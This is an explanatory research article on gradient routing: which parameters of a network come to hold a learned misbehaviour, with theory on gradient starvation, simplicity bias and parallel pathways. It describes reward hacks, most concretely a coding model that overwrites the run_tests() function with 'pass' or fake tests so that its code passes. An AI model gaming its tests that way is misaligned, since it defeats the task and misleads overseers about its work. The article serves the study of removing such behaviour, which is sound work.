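# Which parameters learn a misbehaviour when several parts of a network could each implement it

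## What does it mean for one part of a network to learn a misbehaviour?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers in small steps until the network produces outputs that score well. If the scoring is flawed, the network can also learn behaviour that its developers did not want, such as writing code that rigs its own tests. Which parameters come to produce that misbehaviour is not fixed in advance. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing which parameters training may update on each example, so that an unwanted behaviour collects in one region that developers can later delete. This works only if the behaviour collects there and stays out of the remaining weights. Why that happens in some cases and not others is still largely an open question.

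### Loss, gradient and adapter

Training needs a measure of error. The loss function, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define in the usual way, runs the network on an example, compares its prediction with the right answer and expresses the gap as a single number. The gradient is the list of slopes of that number, one for each parameter: how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly and all the others stayed put. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a short way downhill:

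new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. A parameter with zero gradient on an example learns nothing from it. Gradients also depend on the current state of the whole network, so an example that the network already handles well usually produces a small update, whichever parameters are responsible.

At this stage, developers often freeze a large model's pretrained weights and train an adapter, a small set of new parameters attached to the model. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the new parameters amount to about 1.2% of a model with 135 million parameters and about 0.7% of one with 8 billion.

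### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable, without needing a right answer to copy. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used version for language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer receives an advantage, which is (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of every word in the answer and a negative one lowers it. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt. If all answers in a group earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the rewards contribute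 nothing to the update. The training is on-policy, meaning the examples come from the current model, so a behaviour the model never tries cannot earn reward.

A reward hack is behaviour that earns high reward while defeating the purpose of the task. Ward and colleagues built a very small example, object_qa, in which the 135-million-parameter model SmolLM2-135M answers short questions about household objects. A correct answer earns 1.0. On questions about colour only, each different intensifier from the list "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" earns another 0.1, up to 0.3. Saying that a banana is "actually" yellow is harmless, but the intensifier stands in for behaviour that earns reward and that the developer does not want.

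The task also has a monitor, a classifier that flags the misbehaviour in training examples. Its recall, the share of real cases it flags, is 100% for three of the intensifiers and zero for answers whose only intensifier is "indeed". The table shows four possible answers and the advantages they would receive if they formed one GRPO group.

| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Reward | Monitor | Advantage |
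|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | not flagged | +0.42 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | flagged | +0.65 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | not flagged | +0.65 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | flagged | −1.72 |

While the model still makes mistakes, most of the pressure goes towards getting the colour right. Once all the answers in a group are correct, only the 0.1-point bonus for an intensifier separates them. In a group with two plain correct answers and two correct answers with an intensifier, the mean reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the answers with an intensifier receive +1 and the plain ones −1. Training then pushes the model away from the plain correct answer, which is the one the developer wanted.

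### The same problem in a coding task

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a more realistic case. The model, Qwen3-4B, solves programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. It earns a reward of 3.0 if its code passes all the tests and 0.5 if the code compiles. The prompt mentions that a function named run_tests() will evaluate the solution. The loophole is that if the model's answer defines its own run_tests(), that definition replaces the real one. Models have filled it with a bare "pass", with print statements that check nothing, and with tests written to fit a wrong solution.

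An honest correct solution receives the same reward as a successful hack, but correct solutions are rare at first. The model initially solves about 20% of the standard problems, and all ten runs without a monitor ended in hacking. On an easier set, where it initially solves 49%, 60% of the runs did. Rarity may matter because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If one answer in a group of sixteen passes by cheating and the other fifteen compile but fail, the cheating answer receives an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26.

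The same researchers measured how quickly a model learns the behaviour in an earlier version of this environment. Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to overwrite the test function in 0.09% of its answers. It learned the hack within about 80 to 100 training steps of 256 answers each. In the evaluation after training, it hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases it solved the problem but still overwrote the test function. The evaluation prompts used other names for the function, so the model had learned something more general than writing the word "run_tests".

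That experiment trained only one adapter, so everything the model learned was in that adapter. Deleting it would remove the hack but also any improvement in programming. To remove only the hack, a developer needs at least two places where learning can happen.

### Two branches and one sum

Ward and colleagues provide two such places in every layer of the model. A layer of a language model contains a block known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which takes a list of numbers x and returns another list of the same length. They freeze this block and add two trainable branches beside it, so that the layer computes

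MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

The branch g_R (R for "retain") stays in the model permanently and supplies the always-active weights. The branch g_F (F for "forget") is the designated module, which the developers set aside to hold the misbehaviour and remove before deployment. The network with both branches switched on is the combined model, and the network without g_F is the deployed model. Switching off a component to see what the network does without it is called an ablation, so the deployed model is the combined model with g_F ablated.

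The two branches have the same size and form, with three matrices each. Two of the matrices turn x into a short list of hidden values, 16 per layer in the smallest model. The third, W_down, turns those values back into a list that the layer can add to its output. W_down starts at zero, so both branches initially contribute nothing and the network behaves exactly like the pretrained model. Mathematically, the pair is equivalent to one wider MLP whose new hidden units are divided into two groups.

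Developers can make the same division in a model they train from scratch. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP hidden units in each layer of a small language model. After training, they set those parameters to zero to remove knowledge of a language or of biology. The question of where the learning ends up is the same for knowledge as for a misbehaviour.

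### Why the loss does not settle the location

Suppose the frozen model would answer "yellow", but would say "actually yellow" if a layer added a certain list of numbers, d(x), to its output. The designated module could supply all of d(x), the always-active weights could supply all of it, or the two could split it in any proportion. For example, both branches can have the same first two matrices, with αW_down as the third matrix in g_R and (1 − α)W_down as the third in g_F. Their outputs then add up to d(x) for every α and every input, so the combined model gives the same answers, earns the same reward and has the same loss however d(x) is split.

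This is an instance of a general property of neural networks, that different parameter settings can compute the same function. Zhao and colleagues survey the many ways this can happen. The simplest is to swap two hidden units together with their incoming and outgoing weights. Swapping a hidden unit of g_F with one of g_R in this way doesn't change what the combined model computes, but it moves what each unit does between the part developers delete and the part they keep.

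The cases differ in the deployed model, where g_F has been removed and the layer adds only α × d(x). Removing g_F eliminates the layer's push towards the misbehaviour if α = 0 and has no effect on it if α = 1. In between, the always-active weights still push towards the misbehaviour, but less strongly. Halving the push doesn't necessarily halve the number of hacks, because a language model picks words by comparing their probabilities, and a weak push is enough to change the choice when two words were already close in probability. The amount of unwanted behaviour or knowledge that ends up in the always-active weights is usually called leakage.

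The sum itself also doesn't favour either branch during training. A small change in the output of g_R affects the loss exactly as the same change in the output of g_F would, so both branches receive the same error signal. How each branch updates in response depends on its own weights. Ward and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two freely adjustable matrices are added to the same frozen matrix. The two matrices have identical gradients on every example, whatever their values. They suspect that a weaker form of this effect caused the poor separation they saw with LoRA, a popular type of adapter that modifies an existing matrix, so they used separate MLP branches instead.

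Ward and colleagues ran control experiments in which nothing steered the learning towards either branch. In one, Qwen3-8B worked on arithmetic puzzles, submitting both a solution and the test that checked it. They updated both branches on every example and then removed one. The remaining model still hacked on roughly 22% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. In another, they trained Qwen3-32B on a fixed collection of transcripts from coding agents, about half of which contained hacks. With one branch removed, the model hacked on roughly 80% of tasks when a prompt asked it to, averaged over removing either branch, compared with about 30% for the untrained model. Even if one branch alone led to hacking on every task, the other must have done so on about 60% to produce that average, which makes a clean division between the branches unlikely. This was a single training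 run with an unusually provocative prompt, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that misbehaviour naturally gathers in one place.

When a misbehaviour survives the removal of a component, the remaining weights did not necessarily learn it in training. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), deleting a component can cause later components to adjust, so that the behaviour partly survives and the ablation understates the deleted component's importance. The distinction matters for explaining why the model misbehaves, but it hardly matters to a developer who wants a safe model, since the deployed model misbehaves in both cases.

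### What could tip the balance

Every split gives the same final loss, so something during training must determine which one the network learns. For hacks that the monitor fails to flag, Ward and colleagues distinguish how often they occur in training from how much each one changes the always-active weights. They report only limited evidence on what reduces the size of that change. Three possible causes could affect these two quantities.

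Learning speed is one factor that affects which part learns the misbehaviour. If the designated module learns to produce intensifiers before the always-active weights do, the combined model already receives the bonus. Soon every answer in a group contains the same number of intensifiers, the differences in reward disappear, and the always-active weights have little left to learn from. If the always-active weights learned first, the module would have little left to learn from, and removing it would be much less effective.

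Another is which weights receive gradient. In object_qa, a developer can use the monitor's flag to stop an answer containing "actually" from updating the always-active weights. An answer whose only intensifier is "indeed" is not flagged, so it updates both branches unless something else prevents it.

On-policy exposure concerns which of these answers the model writes. Before training, 8% of SmolLM2-135M's object_qa answers contain a hack, and 6.4% contain one that the monitor cannot flag. If the combined model comes to use "actually" and stops using "indeed", unflagged examples become rare and the always-active weights have fewer chances to learn from them. With a fixed set of transcripts, as in the Qwen3-32B experiment, the model's behaviour doesn't change the examples, so on-policy exposure cannot explain which parameters learned the behaviour.

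## Why can a quickly learned feature stop others from being learned?

The idea that an early learner can leave a later one with nothing to learn from comes from research on classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. In a classifier, the competitors are features, properties of the input that help predict the right answer. Cats and dogs differ in ear shape, for example, but in a carelessly assembled set of photographs they might also differ in brightness. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) deliberately brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture before training. Their network classified new pictures perfectly when they were altered in the same way, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 43.2%, no better than guessing. The network relied on brightness even though the training images still contained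 everything that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

They named this effect gradient starvation. A feature loses its learning signal because another feature already fits the examples.

### How a confident answer weakens the signal

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. When there are two categories, the network computes a score u in favour of the right answer and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−u). The slope of the loss with respect to u has size 1 − p. This factor multiplies the gradient of every parameter that contributes to the score, so the training signal from an example shrinks as p approaches 1.

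Suppose u = a + b, where a comes from brightness and b from the shape of the ears. At the start, a and b are both zero, and p and the signal are both 0.5. If brightness raises a to 4.6 while b stays at zero, p becomes 0.99 and the signal drops to 0.01. The ears are as informative as before, but the weights that detect them now receive a signal fifty times weaker.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues worked this out for a category in which every example contains a common feature and a fraction λ also contains a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other category, so either would be enough to identify an example. Let α and β be the strengths with which the network detects the common and the rare feature, and z the weight that connects this detector to the output. They grow at the rates

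α′ = λz(1 − p_both) + (1 − λ)z(1 − p_common)

β′ = λz(1 − p_both)

where p_both is the network's confidence on examples with both features and p_common its confidence on examples with only the common one. The rare feature learns only from the examples that contain it, and in those examples the common feature has already raised p_both. If β starts below λα, it stays below it. This puts a ceiling on the network's confidence when it sees the rare feature alone:

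| Share of examples with the rare feature | Ceiling if training stops at 99% confidence | Ceiling if training stops at 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

A ceiling of 50% would mean pure guessing. Longer training raises the ceiling, but very slowly. By the same formula, the ceiling for a feature in 10% of examples could reach 99% only after the network's uncertainty about the common feature had fallen to about 1 in 10^20.

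The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that a straight boundary can separate the categories and that examples from different categories activate different hidden units from the start. The experiment with cats and dogs avoids these assumptions, but it doesn't isolate frequency as the cause, because brightness was also a strong and very simple signal, as well as being in every picture.

### From frequent features to strong ones

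*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from frequency to strength. Its simplest example has two groups of points in a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. At first the groups interlock slightly, so no straight line separates them, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both horizontal and vertical position. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap between the groups. The network can now reach almost zero loss from horizontal position alone, and it ignores vertical position. Its boundary runs very close to the points, although a curved boundary would leave much more room. Longer training does not restore the curved boundary, and neither do several standard regularisers, another optimiser or a different architecture.

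To prove something general, they approximate a very wide network by a linear function of its parameters. In this approximation a feature is a pattern across the training examples, which need not match anything a person would call colour or shape. Its strength s measures how readily changes in the parameters move the network's outputs along that pattern. Its response z* is how much the network uses the pattern at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

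dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

that is, if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues prove this inequality when feature 1 is the stronger of the two. The theorem assumes two categories, cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights, the linear approximation, and two features that overlap slightly in the examples where they occur.

Two of these conditions, the overlap between features and the choice of loss, help to explain the mechanism. If no example contains both features, the strength of one has no effect on the model's response to the other. A linear model trained on squared error learns each pattern independently and at its own rate, so a strong pattern does not hold back a weak one in this way.

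The theorem describes the end of training and doesn't track the gradients along the way. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) measures them directly in small models that had learned a shortcut, a feature that works on most training examples but fails in general. The minority of examples that contradicted the shortcut produced roughly 9 to 17 times as much gradient as the examples that agreed with it, because the model already classified the agreeing examples with high confidence. Starvation therefore affects only examples that the leading feature gets right. However, the larger gradient was not always enough to escape the shortcut. In one-layer models that never escaped it, the gradients from the two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions throughout training.

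Another test of the explanation is to interfere with the mechanism. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores, called spectral decoupling. In their linear model, this removes the coupling between features entirely. They tried it on coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, out of a possible 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour, but it also learned the digits' shapes, which outweighed colour when the two disagreed. The researchers used the test conditions to tune the settings for every method they compared, so the result is better evidence about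 the mechanism than about how well spectral decoupling would work in practice.

They also point out that starvation is useful when the leading feature is the right one, because it keeps the network from learning accidental patterns. A developer who sets aside a module for the misbehaviour hopes it will similarly keep the always-active weights from learning it. Harmful starvation also occurs in reinforcement learning, where a hack that already earns full reward can keep a model from learning the intended task.

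### Why simple features tend to win

Gradient starvation explains why a feature that has fallen behind stays behind, but it doesn't fully explain which feature gets ahead. One explanation for that is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features even when complex ones predict as well or better.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from it. The boundary needs one piece if one category has positive values and the other negative, and four if the categories alternate in five bands. To find out which features a trained network uses, they shuffled a feature's values between examples so that it no longer carried information about the answer.

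In one experiment, a single simple feature competed with 249 complex ones, and each feature was sufficient by itself. Shuffling all 249 complex features did not affect the network's performance, but shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the data, networks learned the complex ones without difficulty. The same thing happened with images that showed a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, above a photograph of a car or a truck, where the digit and the vehicle always indicated the same answer. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

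In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of answers, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature, which limited their accuracy on new data to about 95%.

Gradient starvation alone does not easily explain this last result. The examples that the simple feature got wrong should have kept producing a strong training signal, which could have taught the network a complex feature. The networks classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples correctly, so they fit most of these exceptions, apparently by memorising them instead of learning a feature that would also work on new data.

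Shah and colleagues also proved a version of simplicity bias for a network with one hidden layer, using a different loss, the hinge loss. Its slope is constant until the network classifies an example correctly by a fixed margin and zero after that, so the training signal does not fade gradually as confidence grows. Even so, after a small number of steps the network has a large weight on the simple feature, while its weight on a three-band feature has hardly moved from its random starting value. This is probably because the three-band feature gives training no clear direction at first. One category sits at 0 and the other at −1 and +1, so if both outer values are equally common, a larger weight helps on one side and hurts on the other. On this reading, a feature gets ahead because it is simple, and starvation then keeps it ahead. But a feature can also get ahead because it is frequent or strong,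 so starvation can occur between equally simple features.

Much of this evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general definition of a feature, and treat the problem rigorously for networks with one hidden layer. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found a similar pattern in real images of tissue samples, textiles and terrain. Networks based most of their decisions on a few coarse components of the image, such as shading, although the fine detail predicted the answer better. Deleting the coarse components from both the training and the test images raised accuracy by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of everyday objects, it raised accuracy by only 0.6%, so the size of the problem depends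 heavily on the data.

### What can change the winner

More recent work shows that the outcome also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. An update to a matrix of weights is a sum of components of different sizes. Ordinary gradient descent keeps their relative sizes, while Muon, an optimiser that some developers now use for large language models, rescales them to about the same size. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare the two optimisers in simplified networks. Gradient descent learns the strongest component almost completely before it starts on the next. A simplified form of Muon learns all of them at the same speed, and so loses this form of simplicity bias. The theory uses squared error, so gradient descent's one-by-one learning does not depend on the fading signal of cross-entropy.

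Learning all features at once is not always safer. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small image network on handwritten digits and added to each image a single pixel whose position revealed the answer. When the pixel was faint, the network relied on the digit for longer under gradient descent, but began to use the pixel early under Muon. As they made the pixel brighter, Muon became the better choice because the network now learned the pixel first under gradient descent. The better optimiser thus depended on whether the unwanted feature was the stronger one. They tested only small models and leave Muon's behaviour at large scale as an open question.

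The activation function, the non-linear operation inside each hidden unit, also matters. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, returned to images that combine a digit with a photograph. A network with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, used only the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. They searched for new activation functions and found one that steered training towards the photograph and another towards the digit. With enough training, the network came to rely mainly on the digit, the simpler feature, again, so the activation function affected the course of training more than its final result.

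The amount of data can move the balance in either direction. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. A solution costs L bits to describe, plus D extra bits for each of the N examples because its predictions are imperfect. Setting the total costs of a simple and a complex solution equal gives the point at which the complex one becomes cheaper:

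N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

If the complex solution takes 5,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example, it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 50,000 examples. If the simple feature already predicts perfectly, the complex solution saves nothing per example, so its total description stays longer however much data there is. This fits the experiments in which Shah and colleagues made every feature sufficient by itself.

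More data helps when the complex feature is reliable, but does harm when that feature is an unreliable cue that happens to predict the training data very well. Marty and colleagues tested both cases on coloured digits, using colour as the simple shortcut and a large set of watermarks as the complex, unreliable cue. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory assumes that each solution uses a separate set of features and that the switch is abrupt, whereas real networks moved gradually from one feature to the other.

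Randomness in training may also affect which feature a network learns. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models each training example as a player in a game. An example can strengthen either a part of the network that detects a shortcut or a part that detects the correct feature, and its payoff is the reduction in its own loss. In this model, training that averages over all examples at every step settles on the shortcut. Training on small random batches favours the correct feature, while noise in the data favours the shortcut. In a test on coloured digits, accuracy was modestly higher with batches of 128 images (98.06%) than with the full set (97.10%), which agrees with the direction of the prediction. However, the test images had the same mix of colours as the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how either network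 would perform when colour is misleading.

### Competing features and competing parameters

In nearly all of this work, different properties of the input compete. Brightness and ear shape, for example, can differ in frequency, strength or simplicity, and those differences help determine which one the network learns. The designated module and the always-active weights, however, compete over the same property. In the object_qa example, the word "actually" is equally common, simple and well rewarded whichever branch produces it, so such differences can't explain why one branch learns it and the other doesn't.

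In the linear model used by Pezeshki and colleagues, the squared strength of a feature is a sum over all the parameters that can move the output along it. If the always-active weights contribute s_R² and the designated module contributes s_F², the combined model has one feature of squared strength s_R² + s_F². The theorem describes how that feature affects other features, but not how the always-active weights and the module divide the response between them.

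Two of the studies come closer to describing competition between parameters. Li and colleagues assume that separate groups of hidden units handle the shortcut and the correct feature. In a layer of 32 units, they found three that detected the digit and one that detected its colour, but each group still handled a different feature. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to count in cycles with different step sizes. Each layer had two attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a sequence. The network relied more on one head than the other when trained with gradient descent, and used both more equally when trained with Muon. This suggests that the optimiser could also affect how two branches share a misbehaviour, but neither head was meant for removal and the experiment did not measure leakage.

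Only the factor 1 − p carries over from the theory. Both branches share one error signal, so this factor shrinks equally for both once the combined model handles an example well. This can preserve a lead that one branch already has, but since it cannot create the lead, explaining where the lead comes from takes a further argument about the parameters.

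## When two components could both learn the behaviour, what divides it between them?

One component can learn more of a misbehaviour than another simply because it learns faster, and a small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the misbehaviour requires a total contribution of 1, with u coming from the always-active weights and v from the designated module, and the loss is ½(1 − u − v)². This is an illustration, not evidence about language models, whose components contain many thousands of weights and seldom have a fixed target. But it lets us change one factor at a time, which experiments rarely do.

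### One weight in each component

First let u and v each be a single weight that starts at zero. Both see the same error, e = 1 − u − v, so they grow at the rates

u′ = r_u × e

v′ = r_v × e

Here r_u is the learning rate of the always-active weight u multiplied by the share of hack examples that update it, and r_v is the same product for the module. If the learning rates are equal but a mask keeps half of the hack examples from updating u, then r_u is half of r_v.

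Dividing one equation by the other removes the error. Each time v grows by some amount, u grows by k times that amount, where k = r_u / r_v. Growth stops when u + v = 1, which leaves the always-active weight with

u = k / (1 + k)

A component that learns at half the module's rate ends with one third of the behaviour. To end with only 1%, it would have to learn 99 times more slowly than the module. If the rates are equal, an early lead does not grow either. When v is already at 0.4 as u starts to learn, the remaining 0.6 splits evenly, so v ends at 0.7 and u at 0.3.

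The result holds for any loss that depends only on the sum u + v, including cross-entropy as well as squared error. The slope of such a loss is the same for both weights, so they keep the same ratio.

### Two weights in each component

Real components multiply several layers of weights together. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, a theoretical paper from 2013, explains why this matters even in a network without non-linear operations. One could rewrite such a network as a single layer, but it learns in a highly non-linear way because the weights in different layers affect each other's gradients.

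To see the effect here, let u = a × b and v = c × d. The weights a and c start at s, while b and d start at zero. This loosely resembles the branches that Ward and colleagues add to each layer, in which W_down starts at zero and the other two matrices start at random values. The two weights of the always-active component now grow at the rates

a′ = r_u × e × b

b′ = r_u × e × a

Each weight grows in proportion to its partner. At first only b moves, because a's partner is still zero. Once b has grown, a grows too, which makes b grow faster. The solution is a = s·cosh(kθ) and b = s·sinh(kθ), where θ is r_v times the error added up over training. The module follows the same curves with k = 1. Since cosh(x)·sinh(x) = ½·sinh(2x), multiplying each pair gives

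u = (s²/2)·sinh(2kθ)

v = (s²/2)·sinh(2θ)

and θ grows until u + v = 1.

The function sinh(x) is close to x when x is small and close to half of e^x when x is large. If s is large, the components reach the target while θ is still small, and their shares roughly follow their rates, as before. If s is small, θ has to become large, so both components grow exponentially and the faster one's share increases.

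| Starting weight s | Final share of u at half the module's rate | Final share of u at 90% of the module's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 26% |

A small start amplifies the effect of a difference in learning speed. With a small start, the module captures almost all of the behaviour if it learns twice as fast, but not if it learns only 10% faster, even at s = 0.01. If the rates are equal, each component ends with half, whatever the value of s.

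The shares depend on the size of s relative to the required change. Starting at s = 0.1 when the behaviour needs a change of 0.01 gives the same shares as starting at s = 1 when it needs a change of 1. So in this example, the two components would divide a misbehaviour more evenly if the model already almost shows it than if it requires a large change.

The size of the initial weights also matters in larger networks. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, distinguish a "kernel" regime, in which a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, from a "rich" regime, in which it does not. They prove that the scale of the initial weights controls the transition in a family of simple linear networks, and they observe this in non-linear networks too. They study how well the networks generalise, so the link to competing components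 relies on the mathematics being similar.

### A related competition in modular addition

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern, in which whatever is already ahead grows faster. The networks learn to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 23, so that 15 + 10 gives 2. At the start, each hidden neuron's weights are a random mixture of waves with 11 different frequencies. By the end, ten of these waves have almost disappeared, and the weights follow the remaining one.

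For a simplified network with small initial weights, they derive how each wave grows. A wave has a size α in the neuron's incoming weights and a size β in its outgoing weights, and D measures how badly the two are out of step:

α′ ≈ 2p × α × β × cos(D)

β′ ≈ p × α² × cos(D)

where p is 23 in their experiments. A wave therefore grows faster when it is already large and when its two parts are in step. When they are fully in step, a wave grows roughly with the square of its own size. If one wave starts 10% larger than another under that rule, it will have grown a hundredfold by the time the other has grown tenfold.

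The comparison supports only one half of the two-component example, by showing that multiplying weights together can turn a small initial advantage into dominance. But the frequencies in this analysis grow independently early in training, so learning one does not reduce an error that drives the others. They are also different features within one neuron, whereas u and v are two places to learn the same behaviour.

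### Blocking one component for a while

Research on parallel pathways comes closer, because several sets of weights contribute to one sum and share one error. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice introduced the model that later papers use in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) gave the model two pathways and temporarily prevented one from updating. They wanted to understand why covering a young kitten's eye can cause lasting damage to its vision, but the experiment also bears on where a network learns something that either pathway could implement.

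Each pathway had four layers of 100 units. When the researchers blocked one pathway for the first 150 rounds of training, the other learned all the features and kept them after the block ended. A block of the same length starting at round 750 had a negligible effect, and the two pathways ended with equal shares. Blocks that started between these times affected only the features that the network had not learned yet. Networks with non-linear activation functions behaved similarly.

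In a further test, the researchers also permanently removed one feature from the unblocked pathway. The initially blocked pathway then learned that feature and no other. This is good evidence that the block did no lasting damage to the pathway's ability to learn. It learned no other features because the other pathway already supplied them, which left it nothing to learn from.

In the two-component example, briefly blocking one component can greatly reduce its final share of the behaviour. Suppose the rates are equal, s = 0.1, and u can't learn until v reaches 0.1. At that point 90% of the behaviour is still missing, but u ends with only about 2.4% of the total. With one weight in each component, the same block would leave u with 45%.

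With more layers, the final split depends more on how training starts. Suppose the rates are equal, and every weight starts at 0.1 in one component and 0.09 in the other. If each component multiplies two weights, the final shares are about 55% and 45%. With three weights each, they are about 90% and 10%. Kleinman and colleagues likewise tested networks with up to 13 layers and found that an early block of fixed length had a greater effect the deeper the network was.

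This suggests that keeping the always-active weights from learning a hack matters most early in training, before the module has learned it. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers blocked all learning in a pathway, whereas a developer wants the always-active weights to keep learning the intended task.

### How the optimiser can reduce a lead

The calculations so far use plain gradient descent. Ward and colleagues train with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. If half of the hack examples never reach the always-active weights, their gradient from hacks is half as large, but Adam also divides by a number about half as large, so the updates and the shares become equal again. To prevent this, Ward and colleagues estimate the size from the gradient that each branch would have received without masking.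 Adam doesn't cancel a difference in learning rate, because it applies the learning rate after the division.

Adam can also weaken the advantage of being larger. Imagine an idealised version that moves every weight at a constant speed, however large its gradient, and moves the weights in u half as fast as those in v. After time t, the components are

u = (s + t/2) × (t/2)

v = (s + t) × t

At s = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, u ends with about 30%, 22% and 20% of the behaviour. Its share never falls below 20%, however small the start, whereas under gradient descent it is 0.5% at s = 0.01. Real Adam is less extreme because its running estimate lags behind a growing gradient. Even so, a small start doesn't guarantee that the module will learn nearly all of the behaviour in a language model trained this way.

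Step size can have a similar effect. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, studied parallel pathways that start with slightly different weights. With small steps, the pathway that starts ahead ends up with almost all of the signal. With larger steps, it also takes the lead at first, but part of the signal then moves back to the other pathways.

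The reason lies in the sharpness of the solution, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes around it. Gradient descent cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, because each step overshoots. For H pathways of L layers each, Kim and Lee prove that an even division multiplies the sharpness by

H^(2/L − 1)

compared with a solution that uses one pathway. For two pathways of 20 layers, this is 0.54. If the target is 1, the one-pathway solution becomes unstable at learning rates above 0.1. The network then oscillates, and the oscillations transfer signal between the pathways until the solution is flat enough.

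For pathways of two layers, the factor is exactly 1, so this mechanism does not favour an even division. For two pathways of three layers, it is 0.79, and Kim and Lee saw the same rebalancing in a small non-linear network of that size. If this rebalancing also happened between adapters, part of a hack learned by one module could later move to the always-active weights. This is a conjecture, because the theory assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, and Ward and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs use neither.

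### Two adapters on the same matrix

The form of the adapters decides whether a lead can grow at all. A LoRA adapter adds a product of two thin matrices to a frozen matrix W. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix turn it into

W + A₁B₁ + A₂B₂

Suppose each product could be any matrix, so that the layer uses W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. The loss depends only on this sum, and a small increase in an entry of Δ₁ changes the sum exactly as the same increase in the corresponding entry of Δ₂ would. Both matrices therefore have the same gradient on every example, whatever either has learned before.

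Suppose each component has one weight, the learning rates are equal, and flagged hacks have already taught the module much of the behaviour. An unflagged hack that updates both adapters still changes them equally, because the module's earlier learning does not give it a larger share of the new update. Only examples that update just one adapter can change the difference between them.

A real LoRA adapter is more restricted. If G is the gradient for W, a small step in A₁ changes the product A₁B₁ by

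−(learning rate) × G × B₁ᵀB₁

The adapters share G, but each has its own B. If B₁ and B₂ are random matrices with very many rows, B₁ᵀB₁ and B₂ᵀB₂ are close to the same multiple of the identity matrix, and the adapters change in almost the same way. If they have only a few rows, each restricts its adapter's updates to a few directions, and the adapters can learn different things. LoRA is also a product of two matrices, so one adapter's lead over the other could grow, as in the example with two weights. Identical gradients are therefore the limiting case, so the argument applies less strictly to the low-rank adapters that developers normally use.

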